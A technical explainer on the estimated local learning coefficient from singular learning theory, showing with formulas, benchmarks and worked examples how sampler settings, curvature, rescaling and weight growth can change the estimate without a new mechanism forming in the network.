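# Why estimated local learning coefficients change during training without a new mechanism

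## What the estimated learning coefficient measures and what can move it

Training adjusts a neural network's weights to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. Many settings of the weights can give the same loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how freely the weights can vary near a particular setting with almost no increase in loss. A low λ means they can vary in many ways, and researchers then call the loss degenerate around that setting. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameters can produce the same predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted Watanabe's global coefficient to the neighborhood of a single trained network and gave a method of estimating it that runs on networks with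 up to 100 million weights.

Researchers usually estimate λ at a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and plot the estimate, λ̂, against training time. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that rises and falls in this curve coincided with changes in what two small transformers compute. One such change was the formation of an induction circuit, a set of attention heads that lets a language model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. However, λ̂ is a different number from λ, and either can change without the network acquiring a new mechanism, meaning an internal computation by which it produces its outputs. A change in the curve is therefore not secure evidence that a mechanism is forming, although results like these encourage people to read it that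 way.

### Volume scaling

The definition starts from a local minimum w* of the loss L and a ball around it in which no point has a lower loss. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings in that ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero the volume shrinks according to

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a positive whole number, the multiplicity. The exponent λ is the LLC. When m is 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so that λ is also the number of extra bits one needs to specify the weights when an already small error has to be halved.

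Two losses, each with two weights, show how much the exponent can differ. For w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, which gives λ = 1. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its low-loss region is a cross along the two axes. Within the square where both weights are between −1 and 1, the cross has area 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the disc fills less than 0.01% of the square, while the cross fills 19%.

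If the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, the learning coefficient λ is the sum of their contributions. A quadratic direction contributes 1/2, a quartic direction 1/4 and a flat direction 0. A minimum that is quadratic in all d weights therefore has λ = d/2, and each degenerate direction lowers λ.

Curvature, the second derivative of the loss along a direction, does not affect this count. The low-loss region of aw₁² + bw₂² + cw₃² is an ellipsoid with volume (4π/3) · ε^(3/2) / √(abc). Larger curvatures shrink the ellipsoid at every ε, but they change only the constant factor, so λ = 3/2 for any positive a, b and c. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) states the general rule that, at a nondegenerate minimum, the curvatures affect the volume through the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and leave the exponent at d/2. For this reason,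 Hoogland and colleagues advise against picturing λ as the width of a basin.

Lau and colleagues prove the stronger result that no smooth, invertible change of coordinates can alter λ. Such a change multiplies small volumes by factors that stay between two positive bounds, and these factors cannot affect the exponent λ in the limit as ε goes to zero. They add that the argument fails for the volume at any fixed ε. This matters in practice because every estimate of λ from a real network is made at some fixed scale.

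### The estimator and one sampling run

The only known exact method of computing λ requires a technique from algebraic geometry that is intractable for most networks. Lau and colleagues instead perturb the weights at random and measure how far the loss rises:

λ̂ = nβ · ( E[L(w)] − L(w*) )

Here n is the number of training examples and L the average loss over them. The expectation E runs over weights w drawn from a distribution around the checkpoint, the localized posterior:

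p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² )

The first term in the exponent gives higher probability to weights with a lower loss. The inverse temperature β, which always appears in the product nβ, sets the strength of this effect. The second term pulls the draws back toward w* with a localization strength γ. Along a direction in which the loss is flat, only this pull limits the scatter, so the draws spread around the trained value with a standard deviation of 1/√γ, or 0.1 at γ = 100.

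The factor nβ in front converts a rise in loss into an exponent. If the volume follows ε^λ and the sampler weights each excess loss ε by exp(−nβε), the excess loss has a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ returns λ. This works if the volume law already holds at the excess losses the draws reach and the pull of γ is negligible, but neither condition holds automatically. Watanabe's theory guarantees that the estimator is unbiased as n grows when β is proportional to 1/log n and the draws are confined to a bounded neighborhood. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that the Gaussian pull departs from that setting, and Lau and colleagues leave the conditions on γ as a conjecture.

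The draws come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy version of gradient descent. With the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for a two-layer language model of about three million weights, a run goes as follows.

1. Load the checkpoint w* and compute its loss.
2. Pick a minibatch of 100 text sequences, compute the loss at the current weights w, store it, and compute its gradient g.
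3. Change the weights by (η/2)·( −nβ·g + γ·(w* − w) ) plus Gaussian noise of variance η in every weight, where the step size η is 0.001, nβ is 21.7 and γ is 100.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the chain has 200 steps, and run 20 such chains from the same checkpoint.
5. Average the stored losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by 21.7.

The value 21.7 is 100/log 100. In the theory, the n in n/log n is the dataset size, but a large n makes the loss gradient so strong that the sampler needs smaller steps and longer chains, so Hoogland and colleagues use the minibatch size instead. They also reset the random seed at each checkpoint, which gives all checkpoints the same batches and noise and makes the curve smoother. Their printed sampler step has γ/2 where the localized posterior implies γ, and the calculations below use γ. Later work, including *Compressibility Measures Complexity*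 (2025) and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), keeps the estimator but replaces plain SGLD with a variant that adapts its step size to each weight.

### What the estimate becomes at a quadratic minimum

For one kind of minimum the average over the posterior has an exact answer. Suppose that the loss near w* is L(w*) + ½ Σ hᵢuᵢ², where uᵢ is the displacement along the i-th direction and hᵢ the curvature there. The exponent of the posterior is then

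−½ Σ (nβhᵢ + γ)·uᵢ²

which makes each uᵢ an independent Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance 1/(nβhᵢ + γ). The average rise in loss is half the sum of each curvature times its variance, ½ Σ hᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ). Multiplication by nβ gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβhᵢ / (nβhᵢ + γ)

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) derive the same expression in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* and identify it as half of David MacKay's effective number of well-determined parameters. Each direction with positive curvature h contributes between 0 and 1/2. The contribution is 1/4 when h = γ/(nβ) and approaches 1/2, the direction's true share of λ, only when nβh is much larger than γ.

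The published settings are well within the range where this matters. The table gives the estimated contribution of a single direction at the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for their language model and for their other network, a transformer of about 50,000 weights that learns to do linear regression on examples in its input. The true contribution is 0.5 in every row.

| Curvature h | Language model (nβ = 21.7, γ = 100) | Regression transformer (nβ = 66.7, γ = 13.3) |
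|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

At the language-model settings, then, a bowl in three weights with curvature 1 all round has an estimate of 0.27, and the same bowl with curvature 100 has an estimate of 1.43. Both have λ = 1.5. (These are exact averages over the posterior. A sampler with a finite step size overstates the steepest directions, one of several sampler failures that show up in networks whose true λ is known.)

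For directions with little curvature, the formula reduces to λ̂ ≈ (nβ/2γ) Σ hᵢ, so the estimate adds up curvature, at a rate of about 0.11 per unit in the language model. A rise of 20 in λ̂ could come from 40 flat directions becoming steep, or from an average increase in curvature of 0.00006 per weight across three million weights. λ̂ alone does not distinguish these cases, although the first looks like new structure and the second might be only a general steepening of the loss.

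Hoogland and colleagues offer evidence that λ̂ measures more than curvature. In the regression transformer, they tracked the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of all the curvatures, and its largest eigenvalues. From about step 20,000 these fell while λ̂ was still rising, and they showed only one of the four stage boundaries that λ̂ showed. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a perfectly quadratic loss with no change in λ could also show a falling trace beside a rising λ̂. Under the quadratic formula at the regression settings, a direction whose curvature drops from 100 to 10 lowers the trace by 90 and λ̂ by less than 0.01. A direction whose curvature grows from 0.1 to 1 raises the trace by 0.9 and λ̂ by 0.25.

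The formula's accuracy on a real network depends on how far the sampler moves the weights. Ji and colleagues tested it on Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights and 154 released checkpoints, on a task that requires closing nested brackets. They perturbed one attention head or feed-forward block at a time. When the perturbations were 2.5% of the size of a typical weight, the average loss agreed with its quadratic approximation to within 0.04%. Ordinary SGLD moves the weights much farther. At γ = 100 and nβ = 636, the chains ended at a median displacement of about three times the size of a typical weight, and none stayed where the model's predictions were intact. At such distances, the formula still gives the direction in which curvature shifts the estimate, but probably not the size of the shift.

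### Why plateaus mark stages

Hoogland and colleagues use plateaus in λ̂ to divide training into stages, an approach motivated by Bayesian statistics. Given n examples, a Bayesian posterior over the weights concentrates in the region with the lowest free energy, which is approximately nL(w*) + λ log n for the region around a minimum w*. When n is small, a region with a low λ can have the lowest free energy despite its higher loss. As n grows, the loss term matters more, and at some point the posterior jumps to a region with a lower loss and a higher λ. If the second region's loss is lower by 0.01 and its λ is higher by 5, the jump comes at about 4,200 examples. Between jumps, the posterior stays in one region and λ stays constant. By analogy, a flat stretch in the curve of λ̂ over training should mark a period when the network has settled, and a rise or fall between two flat stretches should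 mark a reorganization. To find the flat stretches, they smooth the curve with a Gaussian process, differentiate it with respect to the logarithm of training time, and look for points where the slope is zero or close to it. The result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for "close to zero".

The analogy has two gaps. First, the theory concerns the number of examples, whereas the curve runs over training steps on a fixed body of data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) treats these separately. In its account, λ ranks competing low-loss regions by how much posterior probability they attract, and the dynamics of the optimizer determine when training moves from one to another. Second, the theory concerns λ, but the plot shows the estimate λ̂. A steady drift in curvature can tilt a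 plateau until the procedure misses it, and two opposing drifts can cancel and produce a plateau while the network is still changing. Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, and they check each stage against separate measurements of the network's behavior and internal structure. Those measurements must be the main evidence, because the shape of the curve cannot by itself establish what caused it.

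### Changes without a new mechanism

If λ̂ differs between two checkpoints but the network has acquired no new mechanism in between, λ itself may have changed, λ̂ may have changed while λ stayed the same, or the two estimates may refer to different losses.

A network's λ can change without any change in its outputs on the data. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero everywhere on the line w₁ = 0. If zero loss means that every output on the data is correct, all the networks on that line behave identically on the data. At the point w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1, the loss rises quadratically in one direction and is flat in the other, so λ = 1/2. Weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks the weights, would push a network along the line toward the origin, where λ = 1/4. A change in λ can be hard to tell from a change in λ̂ alone. The exact λ stays at 1/2 until the network reaches the origin, but the curvature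 across the line, 2w₂⁴, shrinks along the way, so λ̂ falls smoothly long before λ drops.

The quadratic formula accounts for most cases in which λ̂ changes but λ does not. Anything that changes the curvatures while nβ and γ stay fixed will change λ̂. A function-preserving rescaling, which changes the weights but leaves every output the same, cannot alter λ, but it can make the loss steeper in some directions and shallower in others. Growth of the weight norm, the Euclidean length of the weight vector, can also affect λ̂ because γ holds the perturbations to a fixed absolute size, so they shrink relative to the weights. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant has the same effect on λ̂ as multiplying nβ by that constant. A different sampler setting changes λ̂ even when the network stays the same.

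Curvature can change enough during training to matter. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that each component's total curvature fell by a median factor of 9.4 during training and rose again late. The components largely moved together. The median rank correlation between two components' curvature histories was 0.91, compared with 0.47 for histories of how much deleting each component changed the model's predictions. A trend that nearly all components share is poor evidence that any particular circuit formed. A component's curvature also depends on weights elsewhere in the network. When Ji and colleagues divided the changes in curvature among groups of weights, the component's own weights accounted for 21%, and weights earlier and later in the network accounted for the rest.

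In principle, raising nβ relative to γ until every direction that is not flat contributes its full 1/2 would remove the dependence on curvature. This is unlikely to work for Pythia-1B, because the curvatures in its components form a continuous range with no gap between steep and flat. Over a hundredfold increase in nβ/γ, the quadratic part of the estimate kept growing, roughly as the 0.6 power of that ratio, and never levelled off at a value that one could report as λ.

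When a checkpoint is not a minimum, the slope of the loss can also move the estimate. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows that for a loss with gradient g and no curvature, the estimate is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. This is negative, and its size depends on how tightly γ confines the draws around the checkpoint. Cai concludes that such an estimate partly measures the localization.

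The remaining possibility is that the loss itself has changed. λ depends on the data distribution as well as on the weights, so researchers can compute a data-refined LLC, which uses the loss on a chosen kind of data. (A weight-refined LLC varies only some of the weights, such as those of one attention head.) Two data-refined estimates can differ at the same checkpoint. When Ji and colleagues varied all eight attention heads in the first layer of the fully trained Pythia-1B together, they obtained 3.90 on synthetic strings of brackets and 0.91 on brackets in natural text. How the loss is averaged also affects the estimate. In one of their experiments, only closing brackets counted toward the loss, but the average ran over all positions in the text, so a batch with fewer closing brackets had a smaller loss and smaller curvatures.

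Reweighting the data usually changes λ̂ but not λ. Ji and colleagues prove that, when loss is measured as the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, two data distributions give the same λ if every input's probability under one is within a fixed factor of its probability under the other. The finite estimates can still differ. Training can have a similar effect on a fixed dataset. As a network fits the easy examples, they contribute less and less to the gradient and the curvature, and the estimate comes to depend on the remaining examples.

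## Deep linear and rescaled ReLU networks, where the true value is known

Estimates of λ can be compared with a known value for only a few networks, mainly deep linear ones. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step in between, so its output is W_M⋯W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but using several makes the loss degenerate because many different sets of factors have the same product. The product is a polynomial in the weights, and its structure makes it possible to do the algebraic geometry that is intractable for most networks. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest λ among all the minima. It uses only the layer widths and the rank of the target matrix, which is the number of independent directions in its output.

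For two square layers of width d and a target of rank r, the formula reduces to

λ = (2dr − r²)/2 + 3(d − r)²/8

when d − r is even. At d = 10 it gives 37.5 for rank 0, 45.5 for rank 4 and 50 for rank 10, whereas a nondegenerate minimum in the same 200 weights would have λ = 100. A rise in λ can therefore mean that the network has learned to pass on more directions, but it can also occur with no change in the function. Suppose that the target is zero. If both layers are zero, λ is 37.5. If the first layer is zero and the second is an invertible matrix, the network still outputs zero for every input, but the loss is now quadratic in the first layer's 100 weights and flat in the second layer's, so λ is 50.

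### Tests up to 100 million weights

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared plain SGLD estimates with the theoretical values from Aoyagi's formula on random deep linear networks. The networks fell into six size classes, from about 1,000 weights to about 100 million. Most classes had about 100 networks, and the class with the largest networks had 54. Each network generated its own training data, which made its weights an exact minimum. The chains ran for 10,000 to 50,000 steps, and only the last tenth counted toward the estimates. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely in every class, though Furman and Lau plot the errors without giving summary figures. The estimates were also close at minima found by ordinary training.

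Hitchcock and Hoogland point out a weakness in this comparison. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among the minima, so it is only a lower bound at a randomly chosen minimum, and an estimator that is slightly too low could look exact. Their 2025 benchmark avoids this by building each network from matrices of ones and zeros, for which the true λ is computable, and then mixing the coordinates in a way that leaves λ unchanged. The benchmark tests the most degenerate minima, where Aoyagi's formula is exact, in four classes from 100,000 to 100 million weights. It also tests generic minima, which are usually less degenerate, but finding λ there requires a slow integer optimization, so these tests are limited to about 10,000 weights.

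Hitchcock and Hoogland ran five samplers on 100 networks in each class. All five reached an average relative error of about zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. Two variants, named RMSProp and Adam after the optimizers they draw on, adapt the step size to each weight. They were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, their estimates varied less, and they ranked the networks correctly more often. The advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million weights, narrower at 100 million and less clear at 100,000.

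The samplers' errors also depended on how degenerate the minimum was. This table's two middle columns come from small networks, with the step size tuned for accuracy.

| Sampler | Most degenerate minima | Generic minima | When the step size is too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low | Accurate | Diverges, or gives plausible wrong values |
| RMSProp | Slightly high at most | Too high | Gives enormous values or diverges |
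| Adam | Slightly high | Too high | Worsens gradually, without a clear sign |

These biases vary with how degenerate the minimum is, so they can distort a curve over training, whereas a constant bias would do little harm. SGLD underestimates λ where the loss is more degenerate, and the adaptive samplers overestimate it where the loss is less degenerate. Both errors exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of minimum, so if a network moved from one kind to the other during training, λ̂ would change by more than λ. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates at generic minima.

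Estimating λ is also much easier in these benchmarks than in the published training studies. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000, and γ is 1. By the formula for a quadratic loss, a direction contributes 99% of its true share once its curvature exceeds 0.0014. At the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for their language model (nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100), the curvature would have to exceed 456. The tests show that SGLD can recover λ when the sampler can resolve even shallow directions, but they provide little evidence of how accurate it is at the language model's settings.

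Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their λ is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the nearby set of minima. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ breaks this rule at the origin, where λ is 1/4 even though one direction leads away from each of its lines of minima. Neither benchmark includes such a case.

### Steps that are too large or too small

The sampler's own errors have an exact form along a quadratic direction. Let h be the curvature, η the step size and κ = nβh + γ. If one ignores the noise from minibatches, each SGLD step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηκ/2 and adds noise of variance η. After T steps from the checkpoint, the variance is

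(1/κ) · [1 − (1 − ηκ/2)^(2T)] / (1 − ηκ/4)

The correct variance is 1/κ. When steps are too large, the denominator 1 − ηκ/4 shrinks and inflates the variance, and the chain diverges once ηκ reaches 4. When steps are too small or too few, the bracketed factor stays below 1 and λ̂ is too low.

Both errors can be large at published settings. In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, η is 0.001, so a direction of curvature 100 would contribute 1.1 to λ̂, more than twice the most it can contribute to λ. Above a curvature of about 180, the chain would diverge. For Furman and Lau's largest networks, the steps were too small, at 2 × 10⁻⁸. After 50,000 steps, a direction of curvature 0.01 reaches only about half its full contribution, and one of curvature 0.001 reaches 7%. In a flat direction, γ = 1 would let the weights drift by 1, but the chain is so short that they drift by only about 0.03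 and the samples stay local.

If an error of 10% is acceptable at either end, a single step size can cover curvatures whose values of κ differ by a factor of about 0.16T, or 8,000 for a chain of 50,000 steps. RMSProp and Adam widen this range because they divide each weight's step by a running average of the size of its gradient, so weights on which the loss depends steeply take shorter steps. This probably explains most of their advantage, but it helps only to the extent that steep directions line up with individual weights.

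Furman and Lau recommend checking that the recorded loss has stopped rising before using any samples in the estimate, because even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate. They also recommend a step size small enough that a Metropolis test, which accepts or rejects each proposed step according to its numerical error, would accept 90–95% of steps. They use the test only as a diagnostic and keep every step. On a small ReLU network, they also compared SGLD with a sampler that computes full gradients and does reject steps. The two samplers' estimates agreed almost exactly on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, so minibatch noise was not an important source of error there.

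### Why one setting can fail early in training

Researchers studying training normally keep the sampler's settings fixed across checkpoints, so that the settings cannot cause differences between them. But the curvature still changes, which changes the sampler's error. If the curvature along one direction in the language model of Hoogland and colleagues fell from 170 to 18, about the same proportion as in a typical component of Pythia-1B, that direction's contribution to λ̂ would drop from 9.2 to 0.45, while its contribution to λ would stay at 1/2. A researcher who tuned the step size on the final checkpoint would see a large early fall in λ̂ caused almost entirely by the sampler.

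The experimental evidence for this problem is less direct. Furman and Lau tuned the sampler once for each size class, and acceptance rates still varied widely between networks in a class. They concluded that the right step size depends on the neighborhood in weight space as well as on the number of weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland followed one attention head of a four-layer transformer through training, using step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. RMSProp gave consistent λ̂ curves across the step sizes, but SGLD did not. The true λ was unknown, so the result shows that the SGLD curve depended on the step size but not which curve was most accurate. Early checkpoints also tend to be far from any minimum, which can make λ̂ negative.

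### Rescaling a ReLU network

The true λ is seldom known for a network with nonlinear layers, but some changes to the weights are known to preserve it. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α. Dividing one layer's weights and biases by α and multiplying the next layer's weights by α therefore leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

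This rescaling is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss, so λ stays the same by the proof of Lau and colleagues. The reason is simple here because the rescaling is linear and multiplies every low-loss volume by the same constant. Cullen and colleagues prove a more general result that covers maps that reduce the number of coordinates. If the loss depends on the weights only through a smaller set of quantities, and these respond independently to small changes in the weights, then λ is the same whether computed from the weights or from those quantities.

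The estimate has no such guarantee. Take a network with two positive weights, a and b, and the loss ½(ab − 1)². The loss depends only on the product, in which it is quadratic, so λ = 1/2 at every minimum. At a = 1/α, b = α, the curvature across the line of minima is a² + b² = α² + 1/α². The pull toward the checkpoint is isotropic, meaning equally strong in all directions, and its strength does not change with α. By the quadratic formula,

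λ̂ = ½ · nβ(α² + 1/α²) / (nβ(α² + 1/α²) + γ)

At the language-model settings, λ̂ is 0.15 for α = 1, 0.24 for α = 2 and 0.48 for α = 10. Doubling one weight and halving the other therefore raises the estimate by almost 60%, while the function and λ stay the same. At the settings of the deep linear benchmarks, λ̂ is 0.50 for all three values of α. Rescaling the pull on each weight to match would make the estimate exactly invariant at any setting, but the standard estimator does not do this.

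Furman and Lau tested the invariance on small ReLU networks. They varied α over eight orders of magnitude, and λ̂ stayed constant to within its statistical error. To do this they needed a preconditioner, a matrix that gives each weight its own step size, because rescaling makes some directions so steep that an ordinary sampler would need impractically small steps. They set it by hand from the known value of α. The steps should shrink in the layer whose weights shrink and grow in the other. (The paper prints these factors the other way round, presumably by mistake.)

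The preconditioner changes how fast the sampler moves in each direction, but the distribution it samples from still contains the isotropic pull. The result therefore suggests that the pull was negligible in this test. Furman and Lau do not give the γ they used there, but they used γ = 1 and a step size of 10⁻⁵ on another small ReLU network. With those values, the pull alone would make the sampler diverge at α = 10⁴, where the preconditioner enlarges some steps by a factor of 10⁸.

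This limits what the test implies for training curves. Nobody knows the right α at each checkpoint of a real network, and Furman and Lau acknowledge that in practice the sampler has to estimate its preconditioner as it runs. RMSProp can estimate suitable step sizes, but it too leaves the pull isotropic. Training studies also often use values of γ far from negligible. In those studies, a shift in relative scale between two layers can change λ̂ in much the same way as in the two-weight example.

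### The strength of the pull

To measure how much γ matters, Cullen and colleagues estimated λ for the same trained model with different sampler settings, and the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. At every step size they tried, λ̂ had a log-linear relationship with γ and was higher when the pull was weaker. They explain that a less confined sampler can reach a larger volume of weights.

The quadratic formula gives a more specific reason. A direction with curvature h stops contributing much once γ exceeds nβh. If the curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in γ removes about the same number of directions, so λ̂ falls linearly with log γ. If γ exceeds nβh in nearly every direction, λ̂ falls in proportion to 1/γ. λ̂ does not settle at λ over any range of γ in either case.

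Cullen and colleagues conclude that λ̂ is difficult to compare with a theoretical value, and that two estimates are comparable only if they use the same settings. They prefer to keep the sampler local by raising nβ before resorting to γ. They also warn that very small steps can freeze the sampler and give an estimate near zero.

### What the estimate measures at a finite temperature

Even a perfect sampler without any pull would measure the loss at a limited resolution. Differences in loss much smaller than 1/(nβ) hardly affect its samples, whereas λ describes the limit in which the resolution becomes perfect. In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (SLT is singular learning theory), Dmitry Vaintrob argues that realistic networks are far from this limit. He accepts λ̂ as a sound measure of the size of a low-loss region at a given resolution, but objects to treating it as a property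 of a singularity, the kind of degenerate point whose geometry determines λ.

Vaintrob's example is a two-layer network with 128 hidden units, 256 weights and a smooth activation function, tanh. Its target output is zero for every input. He writes the network's output as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard set of functions for normally distributed inputs. The loss is the sum of the squared coefficients, which shrink very fast for the higher polynomials. With n examples, coefficients whose squares are far below 1/n have no detectable effect, so λ̂ roughly counts the coefficients that are still detectable. Vaintrob predicted that λ̂ would grow as the square of log n, and a sampling experiment matched this prediction, although he warns that sampling at such low temperatures is unreliable. The quadratic formula cannot account for this growth, because every curvature is zero at the point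 where all weights are zero.

Vaintrob took the true λ to be 64, half the number of hidden units, and concluded that observing this value would take an astronomical amount of data. A reader and Watanabe each told him that the true value is much lower, and he accepted the correction. One can check that it is lower by letting all 128 input weights shrink together, which makes the higher coefficients vanish and leaves only the K lowest to constrain the output weights. The remaining volume shows that λ is at most (128 + K² + K)/(4K + 2), which is about 5.7 at K = 11. If λ̂ followed Vaintrob's quadratic curve to this lower value, the logarithm of the data required would be smaller by a factor of about 3.4.

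Vaintrob maintained that the limit is still very far away. The reader was inclined to agree but questioned how general the example is, since the argument needs λ to grow with the network's width. In a two-layer linear network with one input and one output, λ at zero is 1/2 at any width. Vaintrob agreed that linear networks behave differently, and his post had already made an exception for highly symmetric tasks on linear models, so the success of the deep linear benchmarks is compatible with his objection.

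In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob argues that the theory can fail for linear networks too if the target is only approximately degenerate. He considers fitting a weight matrix from a real network with a product of two narrower matrices. The singular values of such a matrix, which measure how strongly it acts in each direction, fall off roughly as a power law with an exponent of 0.3 to 0.5. With an exponent of 0.4, the thousandth value is still 6% of the largest, so no gap separates the directions that matter from those that could count as zero. He reports that the theory's prediction fails badly here but leaves out most of the derivation. Hitchcock and Hoogland's networks have the gap by construction, because each layer's singular values are either exactly zero or between 0.37 and 2.7.

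For the loss w⁴ + δw², λ is 1/2 for any positive δ. Without a pull and at nβ = 10,000, the estimate λ̂ is 0.27 when δ is 0.001 and 0.50 when δ is 10. The first estimate is lower because the loss looks quartic at that resolution. If training gradually raised δ from 0.001 to 10, λ̂ would nearly double while λ stayed constant, even with a sampler that made no errors.

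## A classifier whose weights keep growing after it has fitted its data

A network has a λ only at a minimum of its loss, and a classifier trained with cross-entropy may never reach one. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it stays above zero as long as that probability is below 1. Once the network labels every training example correctly, larger weights can still lower the loss by raising these probabilities. This growth doesn't change any predicted label, but it does change λ̂.

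### Why there is no finite minimum

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that a linear classifier's weights keep growing after it has fitted separable data. A linear classifier labels an input x by the sign of w·x, and the data are separable if some vector v gives every training example the correct sign. From any finite w, a small step along v increases every example's margin, the distance of its score from zero on the correct side. This lowers the loss on every example, so the slope of the loss along v is never zero and no finite w can be a minimum. Gradient descent with small enough steps still drives the loss to zero, so the weights must grow without limit.

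The weights grow slowly. For a single weight w with loss e^(−w), gradient descent increases w at a rate of e^(−w), so after a long time t the weight is about log t and the loss is about 1/t. Soudry and colleagues show that the weights of a linear classifier also grow logarithmically, in the direction that maximizes the smallest margin for a given weight norm. The same is true for cross-entropy with more than two classes.

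For deep networks, their proof covers only special cases, but *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple argument that applies more widely. In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities, by c^L. If c is greater than 1, this lowers the loss on every correctly classified example without changing any predicted label. In small networks trained on modular arithmetic, after training accuracy reached 100%, the updates became strongly aligned with the direction that scales up the weights, with cosine similarity reaching 0.9 in the output layers.

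A small increase in the weight norm can greatly reduce the loss. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, the weight norm grew by 6%, from 25.9 to 27.5, while the training loss fell by a factor of three, from 0.0001 to 0.00003. Training error was zero at both points, and validation error barely changed, from 8.92% to 8.9%. In the linear case, the direction of the weights also keeps changing very slowly this late in training, which can improve predictions on new data.

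### Loss scale and temperature

Multiplying the whole loss by a positive constant c alters only the constant in the volume law, so λ stays the same. The estimate can change. The loss enters the localized posterior only through the product nβL(w), so the loss cL at inverse temperature β gives the same distribution as L at cβ. The factor in front of the estimator changes in the same way:

nβ · ( E[cL(w)] − cL(w*) ) = cnβ · ( E[L(w)] − L(w*) )

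With the same random noise, even the individual SGLD steps are identical, so rescaling the loss by c is exactly equivalent to multiplying β by c, for any loss and any γ.

If β and γ stay fixed when the loss is multiplied by c, then under the quadratic formula a direction with curvature h contributes ½cnβh/(cnβh + γ) to λ̂. The c cancels when γ is negligible, but λ̂ becomes proportional to c when γ dominates. At the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for their regression transformer (nβ = 66.7 and γ = 13.3), multiplying the loss by 0.01 reduces the contribution of a direction with curvature 1 from 0.42 to 0.02.

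Growing weights rescale the loss in almost this way. For an example with a large margin m, the loss log(1 + e^(−m)) is close to e^(−m), so adding δ to the margin multiplies the loss, and its gradient and curvature with respect to the margin, by e^(−δ). In a real network, the rescaling is only approximate. Margins grow by different amounts, so the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the loss. Larger weights can also make the logits more sensitive to a perturbation, which partly offsets the fall in curvature.

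### One logistic weight

A constructed model with a single weight w shows how λ̂ changes along such a path. Every training example has the input 1 and the same label, and the model gives that label probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The loss is −log p, with gradient g = −(1 − p) and curvature h = p(1 − p). The model predicts the correct label whenever w is positive (p > 0.5), so its prediction stays the same as w grows further.

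The checkpoint is not a minimum, so the calculation has to include the gradient. Near the checkpoint, a displacement u changes the loss by about gu + ½hu². The localized posterior is then a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh + γ), and its mean is −nβg/(nβh + γ) instead of zero. The draws lie downhill of the checkpoint on average. Putting this mean and variance into the estimator gives

λ̂ = ½nβh/(nβh + γ) − (nβg)²/(nβh + γ) + ½nβh(nβg)²/(nβh + γ)²

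The first term is the usual contribution from curvature. The second is the drop in loss from moving down the slope, and the third is the part of that drop that the curvature cancels. Setting h = 0 gives Cai's result for a loss with no curvature. The table uses nβ = 66.7 and γ = 13.3 and combines the two gradient terms.

| p | Weight | Loss | Curvature | Curvature term | Gradient terms | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
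| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.09 | 0.155 | −1.946 | −1.79 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 0.024 | −0.031 | −0.01 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | −0.0003 | 0.002 |

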